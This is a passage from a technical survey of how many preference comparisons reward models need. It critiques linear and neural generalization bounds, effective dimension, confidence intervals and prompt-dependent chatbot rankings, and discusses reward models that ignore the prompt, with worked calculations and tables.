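Several 7-billion-parameter models have embeddings with 4,096 entries (d), and HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons (n), so √(d/n) is about 0.32. The term log(1/δ) is only about 3 for δ = 0.05, which is negligible next to d. Dividing √(d/n) by γ gives about 1.6 if LB = 1 and about 7 if LB = 3, before multiplying by C.

These figures are probably too low, because the lemma's formula for γ doesn't match its proof. If every embedding has length at most L, the difference between two embeddings can have length 2L, and reward differences can reach 2LB. The proof has 2LB in the exponents where the lemma has LB. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) also get 2LB in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*. With this correction, the bounds rise to about 3 and 130.

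The table shows both versions, with C set to 1.

| Largest reward difference allowed | Source of this value | 1/γ | Error bound for 40,000 comparisons | Comparisons needed for a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LB = 1, lemma | 5.1 | 1.6 | 420,000 |
| 2 | LB = 1, proof | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 million |
| 3 | LB = 3, lemma | 22 | 7.1 | 8 million |
| 6 | LB = 3, proof | 405 | 130 | 2.7 billion |

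A reward model that scores every response zero has an error on any pair of at most the largest reward difference allowed, which is 1, 2, 3 or 6 in the four rows. In every row, this is smaller than the bound for a model trained on 40,000 comparisons. Unless C is well below 1, the lemma therefore guarantees no more accuracy at this sample size than a developer could get without any data.

More data would eventually help. The 26 million curated pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would be enough for the first three rows, but not the fourth. A better estimator can't do much better in general, since Zhu and colleagues point to a matching lower bound for the rate √(d/n). Any improvement has to come from features of real data that the lemma doesn't take into account.

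### Why trained models do better than the bound

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on 6,400 randomly chosen comparisons from UltraFeedback-binarized, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with one pair of responses labeled using scores from GPT-4. They used the usual loss and 4,096-entry embeddings from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The reward model picked the preferred response in 69.5% of held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They measured 1/γ during training at about 172, with a spread of 85. With that value, the bound for 6,400 comparisons would be 137.

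Accuracy is an easier target than the lemma's, because the model only has to get the sign of each reward difference right. The dataset also makes the task easier, because its makers paired the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt with a random one of the other three, so the two often differ clearly in quality. But these two reasons alone don't explain the gap between a bound of 137 and a working model.

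Much of it comes from γ, which assigns every comparison the smallest slope of the logistic function. A 1/γ of 172 corresponds to a reward difference of about 5, at which annotators agree 99.4% of the time. Few pairs are that one-sided, and if all reward differences were close to zero, 1/γ would be about 4.

Li and colleagues reduce this loss by weighting each comparison by its own slope. In their analysis the factor 1/γ becomes √(1/γ), which would reduce 172 to 13. However, their bound also contains the factor (log(n/δ))², which is about 185 for 40,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. At this sample size, the new guarantee is no tighter unless its unstated constants are small. The theorem also requires very strong regularization. With LB = 1 and d = 4,096, the regularization term is at least 28 times as large as the most that 40,000 comparisons could contribute in any direction. The guarantee therefore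 does little to explain the better results that Li and colleagues report for their method.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for a learner that chooses which pairs to compare as it goes. The bound on its total loss from choosing inferior options avoids the damaging dependence on 1/γ, and comparisons are as efficient as observing rewards directly. This is probably because the learner soon compares mostly good options with each other, and labels are most informative when the rewards are close. Developers with a fixed dataset don't have this advantage.

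The dimension d is also misleading. Most of the variation in embeddings may lie in far fewer than 4,096 directions, and Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. Their proof can take account of this. Let s₁, …, s_d be the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much the differences vary in d perpendicular directions. In the general version of the lemma, d is only an upper limit for the sum

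d_λ = s₁/(s₁ + λ) + … + s_d/(s_d + λ),

which statisticians call the effective dimension. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is much larger than λ and as nearly 0 if it is much smaller.

Suppose, for illustration, that the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. With λ = 0.001, the effective dimension is 49 instead of 4,096. If L and B are both 1, the bound for 40,000 comparisons drops from 3 to about 0.34, even with the extra term λB². That guarantee would be useful if C is not large. The eigenvalues of real embeddings may fall more slowly, and developers would have to compute them to know.

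Regularization is essential here. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear model can almost always fit random labels perfectly if it has noticeably more than half as many weights as there are labels. A model with 4,096 weights could therefore fit 6,400 random labels without an error, and real labels are easier to fit. The unregularized maximum likelihood estimate would then be infinite, as it was after the first three comparisons in the example. The lemma avoids this by limiting the length of the weight vector to B. In practice, developers get a similar effect by starting from small weights and stopping training early.

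Liu, Shi and Sun note that the embedding usually changes during training. This can strengthen the features that matter for preferences, so the model needs fewer comparisons to find their weights. But the lemma no longer applies, and when Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, part of the error remains no matter how large n becomes.

### Errors that the Σ-norm does not count

A small Σ-norm error means only that the model is accurate on embedding differences like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the first weight has no effect on the likelihood. The fitted value of that weight could be wrong by 1,000 without adding to the Σ-norm error.

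This is harmless if the first entry describes only the prompt, because the entry then cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. But if the entry records whether a response contains computer code, and both responses in every training pair contain code, a policy that later chooses between code and plain text would depend on a weight that the data never determined.

Most cases are less extreme, with some variation in every direction but much less in some than in others. For a new pair with difference z, the error in the reward difference is at most

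‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The second factor is large if z points in a direction that was rare in the data. In the four-prompt example, its square is 1.6 for a pair that differs only in accuracy, by 1, a difference that occurred twice. For the two emails, whose difference is (2, −1), the square is 5.6.

The average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the training pairs is always d. In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for a typical training pair is therefore √4,096 = 64 times weaker than the guarantee for the average error. This is because the whole error might lie in the direction of that one pair, although it cannot lie in the direction of every pair at once.

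An invertible Σ also determines all the weights, and therefore the reward of every response on one common scale. In the example, the model can score a certain recipe above a certain tax answer, even though no annotator compared answers to different prompts. This ranking depends on the assumption of linearity, because the labels alone cannot establish it.

### Confidence intervals for single rewards

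*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals that show how far a developer can trust one particular score, which a bound on the average error does not show. The paper assumes a linear reward with a known embedding and lets annotators' reliability vary with characteristics such as age or education. As the number of comparisons n grows, the distribution of any response's estimated reward approaches a normal distribution around the true reward, and its standard error shrinks as 1/√n. This result also does not require prompts to repeat.

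In simulations with three reward weights and two reliability weights, the 95% intervals for the weights contained the true value in 95.8% of cases with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600. But even with 600 comparisons, the intervals had an average length of 1.26, while no true weight was larger than 0.5. A typical interval would therefore have been too wide to show whether a weight was positive.

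The theory keeps the number of weights fixed while n goes to infinity. Even the smallest of these simulations had 40 comparisons per weight. A reward model with 4,096 weights and 40,000 comparisons has about 10 per weight and would need about 164,000 comparisons to reach 40. The theory also requires the differences to vary in every direction, which rules out embedding entries that describe only the prompt.

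Liu and colleagues also miscalculate the interval for the difference in reward between two responses. They add the variances of the two estimated rewards, reasoning that the responses are independent because they come from different language models. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated even when the responses come from different models. The variance should be computed from the difference between the two responses' embeddings.

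With the 400 prompts in the earlier example, the correct interval for the difference between the two emails is 0.77 to 1.75. Adding the variances gives 0.01 to 2.51, which is two and a half times as wide. If the responses had opposite embeddings, adding the variances would instead make the interval too narrow. Liu and colleagues provide a more cautious formula for dependent responses, which is valid in both cases but gives even wider intervals.

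### When the items are chatbots

Confidence intervals are easier to justify when comparing a fixed set of chatbots. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each chatbot's score depends on the prompt. A vector x describes the prompt, chatbot i has its own weights θᵢ, and its score is x·θᵢ, so one chatbot can be better at anatomy and another at poetry.

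This is a special case of the linear reward model. The embedding has one block for each chatbot, with x in the block for the chatbot that wrote the response and zeros in the others. Unlike the usual embedding, this embedding contains no information about the text of the response. The model therefore predicts how well a chatbot tends to do on a kind of prompt, and it gives the same score to a good answer and a poor one from the same chatbot to the same prompt.

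Lu and colleagues allow any number M of judgments on each prompt, including one. With t prompts, the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√(tM), apart from a logarithmic factor. At this rate, once there are enough varied prompts, a second judgment on an old prompt reduces the error as much as a first judgment on a new one. Repeated judgments can reveal that a model is wrong, as the previous section showed, but they have no special value for fitting a correct model.

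After a correction for bias, the estimated weights are approximately normal, so confidence intervals can be computed for them. In simulations with 5 and 10 items and 10-dimensional prompt vectors, coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as the amount of data grew. The simulations used 500 prompts with 20 or 50 judgments on each, which are favorable conditions.

Lu and colleagues also ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They reduced the embedding of each question to 10 numbers, which left 50 weights to estimate. Over 5,000 rounds, each question came up about 50 times. GPT-4o mini ranked first. The experiment doesn't test whether scores are linear in the prompt vector, because the "true" weights used to measure error came from fitting the same linear model to all the data.

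With all 4,096 entries of the embedding, the 53 chatbots in Arena 140K would need 217,088 weights, more than the dataset's 128,287 comparisons. With the embedding reduced to 10 entries, they would need 530.

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) apply a similar model to ten chatbots from that dataset. They describe each prompt by ten yes-or-no tags, such as "code" or "creative writing", and compute confidence intervals for each chatbot's rank. Their theory assumes that the tags vary enough and that a chain of comparisons connects all the chatbots, but it doesn't require repeated prompts.

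Even with so few weights, most of the ranks are uncertain. For prompts tagged only as creative writing, DeepSeek-R1 ranks first, with a 95% interval from first to seventh. For problem solving, Amazon Nova ranks eighth, and its interval covers all ten places. One of the few clear results is Grok-4's first place on prompts tagged only for specificity, where its interval contains no other rank. But Avelar Menendez and colleagues report 100 such intervals, and each has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rank, so a few are probably wrong. Many real prompts also have several tags, in which case a ranking for a single tag relies on the assumption that the effects of tags add up.

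## How fast neural reward models learn

Unless the embedding already contains suitable features, a linear reward model's score can only rise or only fall with length, so it cannot represent a preference for answers that are long enough but not too long. A neural network can learn such a preference. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) trained networks with layers of 1,024, 512 and 1 units on 2,048-entry embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model. Each network had about 2.6 million weights, more than 60 for each of the 40,000 training comparisons. The networks still ranked responses to new prompts usefully, although they should have learned almost nothing if the error depended on the number of weights, as it does in the linear bound.

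### What replaces the number of weights

Statisticians get around this by limiting the true reward function instead of the network. They usually assume it is smooth, so that responses with similar embeddings have similar rewards. The Hölder smoothness, β, measures how smooth the function is. If β = 1, the reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two embeddings. If β = 2, the same kind of limit applies to the reward's slope, which rules out sharp kinks. Larger values of β restrict higher derivatives.

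If the reward is smooth, a comparison also provides information about nearby embeddings, so the number of comparisons needed depends on how many separate neighborhoods there are. Splitting the range of each embedding entry in half gives 2^10 = 1,024 cells for an embedding with d = 10 entries. If responses were spread evenly, 40,000 comparisons of two responses each would put about 78 responses in each cell. With d = 4,096 there are 2^4096 cells, and practically every response would be alone in its cell.

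The actual calculation balances two errors:

1. To come within ε of any β-smooth reward function, a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/β) nonzero weights. For β = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000 weights at d = 10 and 10^2048 at d = 4,096.
2. Fitting that many weights to n comparisons adds a squared error of about ε^(−d/β)/n.

The best network size makes the second error about as large as ε², which gives a squared error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)). In ordinary regression, where each data point is a noisy value of the function itself, no method can improve on this rate in general. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) credits this result to Charles Stone's work of the early 1980s.

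### Two bounds for reward models

Sun and colleagues prove a similar bound for Bradley-Terry labels. They assume a known, fixed embedding with entries between 0 and 1, a β-smooth reward, and a sparse network that training fits almost perfectly. Their measure of error is the truncated KL risk, which is the average extra log loss from using the predicted probabilities instead of the true ones. They cap each log ratio at a number B, so that one wildly overconfident prediction cannot make the average infinite. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor for the network's depth, the risk is at most

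n^(−(1+α_tail)β / ((1+α_tail)β + d)).

The exponent α_tail, which is between 0 and 1, limits how often preferences are near-certain. The probability that a given response has a less than t chance of winning its comparison must be at most C·t^α_tail, for some constant C. At α_tail = 0 this condition imposes no restriction, and at α_tail = 1 the convergence bound matches the rate for ordinary regression.

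The restriction seems unnecessary for predicting preferences. An error of Δ in the reward difference raises the expected log loss by at most Δ²/8, no matter how certain annotators are. Using this bound in the proof gives the faster rate for every smooth reward. Near-certain preferences do make it harder to estimate the reward difference itself.

The theorem does not require any prompt to repeat. Because the same network scores both responses, the rate depends on the d entries of one embedding rather than the 2d entries of both. With β = 2, d = 10 and α_tail = 1, halving the risk takes 11 times as many comparisons, whereas it would take 64 times as many if the rate depended on all 20 entries.

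Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret instead. This is the average true reward that a policy loses by picking the response with the highest learned reward instead of the best response. For N comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most on the order of

{ d^β · N^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/N) }^(1/(3−2α_margin)).

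Both papers use the letter α, but α_margin measures how clearly the best response wins. For any given alternative, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability below ½ + t must be at most a constant times t^(α_margin/(1−α_margin)). If its chance of winning were spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts, α_margin would be ½. Values near 1 mean that near-even comparisons are very rare.

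Luo and colleagues assume that every prompt has the same finite set of responses and that the comparisons connect these responses well. These assumptions might suit a system that recommends one of five films. But a language model writes a different response almost every time. If each response counted as a separate item in the set, single-comparison data would leave the items disconnected and the bound infinite.

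The rate is also slower than it needs to be. The term N^(−β/(d+2β)) bounds a squared error, but its exponent is half the one for ordinary regression. The proof bounds the gap between training loss and true loss for every network at once, which gives an error term of about 1/√N. A finer argument, like the one Sun and colleagues use, gives 1/N.

### From ten dimensions to 4,096

With β = 2 and d = 10, the term N^(−β/(d+2β)) is N^(−1/7), so halving it takes 2^7 = 128 times as many comparisons. With the same β and d = 4,096, the term is N^(−1/2050), and halving it takes 2^2050 times as many, a number with 618 digits. At that dimension, going from one comparison to the 26 million used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 would lower the term by less than 1%.

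The table gives the same calculation for other dimensions, along with the faster rate for ordinary regression.

| Dimension | N^(−β/(d+2β)) at 40,000 comparisons | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to halve the error at the regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 23 times | 5 times |
| 10 | 0.22 | 128 times | 11 times |
| 20 | 0.41 | 4,096 times | 64 times |
| 38 | 0.60 | 2.1 million times | 1,448 times |
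| 4,096 | 0.995 | 2^2050 times | 2^1025 times |

Even in ten dimensions, these rates describe how quickly the error falls, not how large it is. Luo and colleagues' bound multiplies the term by d^β, which is 100 here, so with 40,000 comparisons the bound is 22 before any other constants. Reducing this to 0.5 would take about 10^16 comparisons. Sun and colleagues' bound omits its constants, but the number of weights their proof's network may need includes the factor 423(d + β + 1)^(3+d), which is about 10^17 at d = 10.

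A very smooth reward would also speed up learning. If β were as large as d, the exponent in Luo and colleagues' bound would be 1/3, and halving the term would take only 8 times as much data, but the factor d^β would be astronomical. In practice, reward models learn something useful from tens of thousands of comparisons, which the theorems can explain only if rewards vary along far fewer than 4,096 directions.

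### How many directions matter

This could happen in two ways. The embeddings might lie close to a k-dimensional curved surface, in which case k is their intrinsic dimension. Or they might fill many dimensions while the reward depends on only k of them. In either case, a suitable method can learn at a rate that depends on k instead of d. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) cites several theorems of this kind for low-dimensional data. Luo and colleagues' own theorem does not cover embeddings on such a surface, because it assumes the inputs have a density over all d dimensions.

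There is some evidence that embeddings have low intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of roughly 5 to 38 for models whose embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 entries, on both synthetic and real datasets. But these were language models, not reward models. The number of comparisons needed also depends heavily on the intrinsic dimension k. At the regression rate, halving the squared error reached with 40,000 comparisons would take about 450,000 comparisons if k = 10 and 58 million if k = 38.

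*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by analyzing the preferences themselves. It applied sparse autoencoders, which break an embedding into many features with only a few active at once, to seven preference datasets. A small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 concepts in six datasets, including whether a response had several paragraphs with headers.

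*SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from features of this kind. For TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". A single scoring layer on top of the selected features could tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

If a reward were linear in ten known concepts, the linear bound, ignoring its constant, would fall from 3.0 to 0.15 for 40,000 comparisons and reward differences of up to 2. Dependence on a few concepts is probably the best available explanation of why reward models learn from so little data. But developers don't know the concepts in advance, and finding them also takes data. The rest of the signal, such as whether a particular legal argument is sound, may depend on many more directions.

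Other work also finds or assumes low-dimensional structure. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) learns rewards for short clips of behavior from 60 comparisons per task, which the method chooses itself. After some initial training, it searches only a 200-dimensional subspace of the network's weights, not of the embedding. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the reward is a sum of components, each of which depends on one direction inside a low-dimensional subspace. This assumption makes the mathematics tractable, but it is not evidence about real rewards.

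Fewer embedding dimensions may be better even with unlimited data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the embedding cannot distinguish responses that annotators treat differently. Agreement cost arises when annotators' pooled preferences form cycles, which no single score can represent. A richer embedding reduces embedding loss but can reveal more cycles. In the paper's experiments with jokes, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

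With unlimited data and perfect fitting, however, adding entries to an embedding cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because the reward model can ignore them. In Dong and colleagues' example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The loss is entirely embedding loss if the embedding represents A and C identically, and entirely agreement cost if it separates all three responses. In both cases the best reward model gives all three the same score, so the total loss is the same. The intermediate optimum in the experiments must therefore come from imperfect fitting, or from embeddings that are not strict extensions of smaller ones. Embeddings with fewer dimensions still need less data, which is the usual reason for preferring them.

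### Clear preferences and near-certain ones

A policy that picks the highest-scoring response needs only the correct ordering. It picks the wrong response only if the errors in two responses' scores add up to at least the difference between their true scores. Small errors therefore rarely change the choice when most prompts have a clear best response. They change it more often when many prompts have nearly tied top responses, but the response chosen by mistake is then only slightly worse than the best one.

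This reasoning gives a better bound than Luo and colleagues'. Their proof charges the largest possible reward for every prompt with a large error, even though the loss cannot exceed the error. Using the smaller charge changes the exponent from 1/(3−2α_margin) to 1/(2−α_margin). The difference is large at d = 10 and β = 2, even with their slower rate for the squared error:

| α_margin | Data needed to halve the regret bound, Luo and colleagues | With the smaller charge |
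|---|---|---|
| Near 0: close calls may be common | 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
| ½ | 16,384 times | 1,448 times |
| Near 1: close calls are very rare | 128 times | 128 times |

Clear preferences therefore help, but less than the published bound suggests. They also do not make the rate practical at d = 4,096, where even the value in the last row would become 2^2050.

The size of a reward difference is harder to estimate when one response is strongly preferred. Sun and colleagues show that the error in a reward difference is roughly the error in the preference probability p divided by p(1 − p). Near 50%, changing p by one percentage point changes the reward difference by 0.04, but raising p from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, whereas Luo and colleagues recommend using pairs with clear preferences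 and possibly filtering out ambiguous ones.

A calculation for a single pair shows that the two recommendations serve different goals. The third column is the number of independent labels needed for a majority vote to pick the better response with 95% probability. The last column is the number needed for a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 around the reward difference.

| True reward difference | Preference probability | Labels needed for the ordering | Labels needed for the size |
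|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | About 270 | 62 |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 78 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 340 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1 | 6,200 |

With single-comparison data, these labels would have to come from similar pairs on other prompts. In Luo and colleagues' bound, a larger α_margin improves the exponent, but the bound also includes the linear bound's factor of 1/γ, which grows with the largest reward difference allowed.

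*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the sample complexity of Bradley-Terry training grows exponentially with the maximum reward. It proposes judging reward models by how well they predict which response wins, and questions whether comparisons define a numerical reward or only an ordering. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, depends only on the ordering. KL-penalized optimization also depends on the size of the reward differences, so a developer who uses it cannot ignore errors in the last column.

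Filtering out ambiguous pairs can remove noisy labels from the training data. But the regret bound depends on the prompts the policy will face, and filtering does not change how close the best responses are on those prompts.

### Simulations with ten inputs

Luo and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with ten inputs and two possible responses per prompt. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each experiment 50 times. Regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. Developers may therefore not need to know β in advance to choose a network size. For this sample size and β = 2, the network specified by the theorem would be more than a million units wide and 48,384 layers deep.

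In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues made between 10% and 80% of the training labels ambiguous by replacing the true preference probability with a random number between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous labels rose, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs. Two other reward functions gave the same pattern.

These results show that noisy labels hurt learning, but they provide little evidence about the theorem's margin condition, because the true reward gaps, which α_margin describes, stayed the same throughout. The replacement probabilities were unrelated to the true rewards, so the replaced labels were almost pure noise. If 80% of labels are replaced, a response that should win 98% of the time wins about 60% of the time on average.

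The simulations also don't test how learning speed depends on dimension. In all of them, the reward depended on a single weighted sum of the transformed inputs, so it varied along one direction rather than ten. The experiments used a fixed number of comparisons, so they don't test the rate either. The results are consistent with the idea that neural networks learn quickly when few directions matter, but they don't show how much learning slows when many matter.

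### Bounds from 2026

Several newer results replace d with other quantities. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) gives a bound for trained networks that depends on the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings and on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the output can change with the input. The bound therefore doesn't depend on d = 4,096, but it isn't specific to preferences, and a developer would have to measure both quantities for a reward model.

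*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a prior. Its reward model describes each prompt and response by random hidden variables, such as how important safety is for that prompt. The bound on how often the model misranks a pair is the training error plus roughly √(D/(2N)), where N is the number of training comparisons and D measures how far the fitted distributions of these variables are from the prior, summed over all comparisons. D therefore normally grows as fast as N. If each comparison contributes 0.5 to D, the added term stays at 0.5 however much data the developer collects, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the model does better than guessing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require an average contribution of 0.02, which would keep the distributions so close to the prior that the hidden variables could do little to distinguish one response from another.

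*Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) combines a neural function of the features with a separate score for each item. The separate scores are useful for ranking chatbots or athletes that compete repeatedly, but in single-comparison data, one label cannot determine them.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a lower bound that holds for every learning method. The bound is in terms of coverage and how well the model class can approximate the true reward, not d. In the hard case used in the proof, an unknown sign for each prompt determines which of two responses is better. The signs are unrelated, so a comparison on one prompt provides no information about the others, even with a larger network.

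## What trained reward models carry over to new prompts

Reward models often rank around 70% of held-out pairs correctly, so preferences on different prompts must have something in common. The models mostly learn preferences that hold for nearly every prompt, such as a preference for accuracy. They do worse on preferences that depend on the prompt.

### When the model cannot represent the preferences

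The bounds for linear and neural models assume that the model can represent the true reward, at least approximately. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what Bradley-Terry training finds when it cannot. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability p, and the model predicts q. The expected loss on this pair is

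−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) measures the noise in the labels, which no model can remove. The KL divergence, p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), is zero only if q = p. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the reward function whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true preferences, averaged over the comparisons in the data. This holds even if no prompt repeats.

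Pukdee and colleagues ran a test with 16 artificial items that served as both prompts and responses. They generated labels from a Bradley-Terry model and from an altered version that no single score can represent, but whose closest Bradley-Terry model is the original. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 with the original model's labels, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with the altered version's. In both cases the fitted rewards ended up much closer to those of the original model, so most of the remaining error in the second case came from the difference between the original model and the altered version. The largest dataset had about 8,000 comparisons per prompt, so the test shows what happens when data are plentiful.

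With one pair per prompt, the more likely problem is an embedding that barely distinguishes prompts on which people want different things. Suppose 75% of prompts ask for detail, and annotators choose the longer response to them 90% of the time. The other 25% ask for brevity, and annotators choose the longer response to them only 10% of the time. If the embedding does not capture which was requested, the best single prediction is that annotators choose the longer response 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, so the model scores the longer response higher on every prompt. If the developer collects more requests for brevity, so that they make up 60% of the data, the average falls to 42% and the model favors the shorter response on every prompt. The mix of prompts therefore determines which preference the model learns, whereas it would affect only how precisely the model learns if the model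 could represent the true preferences.

This can also happen when the embeddings are only nearly identical. Predicting 90% on one kind of prompt and 10% on the other requires reward differences of 2.2 and −2.2. If the embedding difference changes by only 0.01 in a single entry between the two kinds of prompt, the weight on that entry must be about 440. A penalty on large weights, or training for only a single pass through the data, will normally keep the weight far smaller, and the model will predict close to the average.

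Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are sampled independently from two separate sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often the "good" source produces it and how often the "bad" one does. They note that developers can arrange this, for instance by using a strong and a weak language model. But the reward then measures which model a response is likely to have come from, which depends only partly on quality. For example, if a harmless mannerism appears in 2% of the strong model's responses and 0.5% of the weak model's, independently of everything else, it would add 1.4 to the reward of any response that contains it, on every new prompt.

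### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

When each prompt is compared only once, a reward model can take an even simpler shortcut and ignore the prompt. Since nearly every response appears with only one prompt, any reward function r(x, y) has a counterpart that depends only on the response and gives each training response the same score as r does. The two functions have the same training loss, so only the network's structure and earlier training can favor the one that uses the prompt.

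In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this shortcut in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The reward differences stayed centered on their original values. This suggests that the model uses the shortcut, but it does not prove that the scores were wrong. If the new prompt is a tax question and both responses are recipes, both are useless, but a reader might still prefer the better-written one.

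Mao and colleagues measured the effect by splitting each reward difference into a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. If Δr(x) is the difference between two responses' rewards under prompt x, the prompt-free part is the number t for which σ(Δr(x) − t) averages one half over the prompts that could have led to both responses. For example, if three equally likely prompts give reward differences of 3, 1 and −1, then t is 1, and the prompt-related parts, Δr(x) − t, are 2, 0 and −2.

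In practice, each pair of responses comes with only one prompt. The method therefore estimates the prompt-free part of their reward difference by sampling other prompts and weighting each by how likely it is to produce those responses. If the sample included the original prompt and the responses were long, exact weights would give that prompt almost all the weight, and almost the whole difference would count as prompt-free. The split therefore depends on how one approximates the weights.

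A more direct test changes the prompt so that the label should reverse. Mao and colleagues started from SHP, a dataset of preferences between Reddit comments. For half of the pairs, they added a copy with the opposite label and an extra sentence in the prompt. This sentence asked for the shortest possible response if the original label favored the longer one, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A model that takes the sentence into account can fit both the original pair and its copy.

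They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on these data in the usual way. It scored 46.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. The part of its reward that did not depend on the prompt was higher for the originally rejected responses, so the added copies had outweighed the original labels. Both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. A larger model might also separate the two kinds of prompt more easily.

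To address this, Mao and colleagues postpone pairs on which the prompt-free part already strongly favors the chosen response. This brought the small model back to 51.6%. With Llama 3 8B and 300,000 ordinary pairs, it raised RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82%. Ordinary training may therefore leave useful information in the prompt unused, although some of the gain could come from spending more training on difficult pairs. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues instead train a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the response, and use the decoder's error to regularize the reward model.

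### A benchmark in which the prompt decides

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark on which a score that ignores the prompt cannot beat chance. It has 1,097 sets of four responses, each set built from a prompt in an existing chat, writing, reasoning or safety dataset. Language models wrote the four responses in clearly different styles, which varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. In one set, the responses define armed robbery. A terse, formal definition is paired with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual one with a request from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

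So each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to three others. A score that does not depend on the prompt gets exactly 50% of pairs right and picks the best of four responses 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and language-model judges. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70.0%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, had the highest accuracy at picking one response from four, at 49.3%.

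These figures also show how often the prompt changes a ranking. Each pair consists of two responses to different prompts, and the model ranks them under both prompts. If it ranks the same response higher both times, it gets one comparison right and one wrong. If its ranking reverses, it gets both right when it prefers each response under that response's own prompt, and both wrong when it does the opposite. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 100% therefore gives the share of pairs with correct reversals minus the share with wrong ones.

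| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Correct minus wrong reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 40 points |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four responses at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 40 points |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% | 25 points |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% | 11 points |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 25.2% | 0 points |
| Any prompt-free score | 50% | 25% | 0 points |

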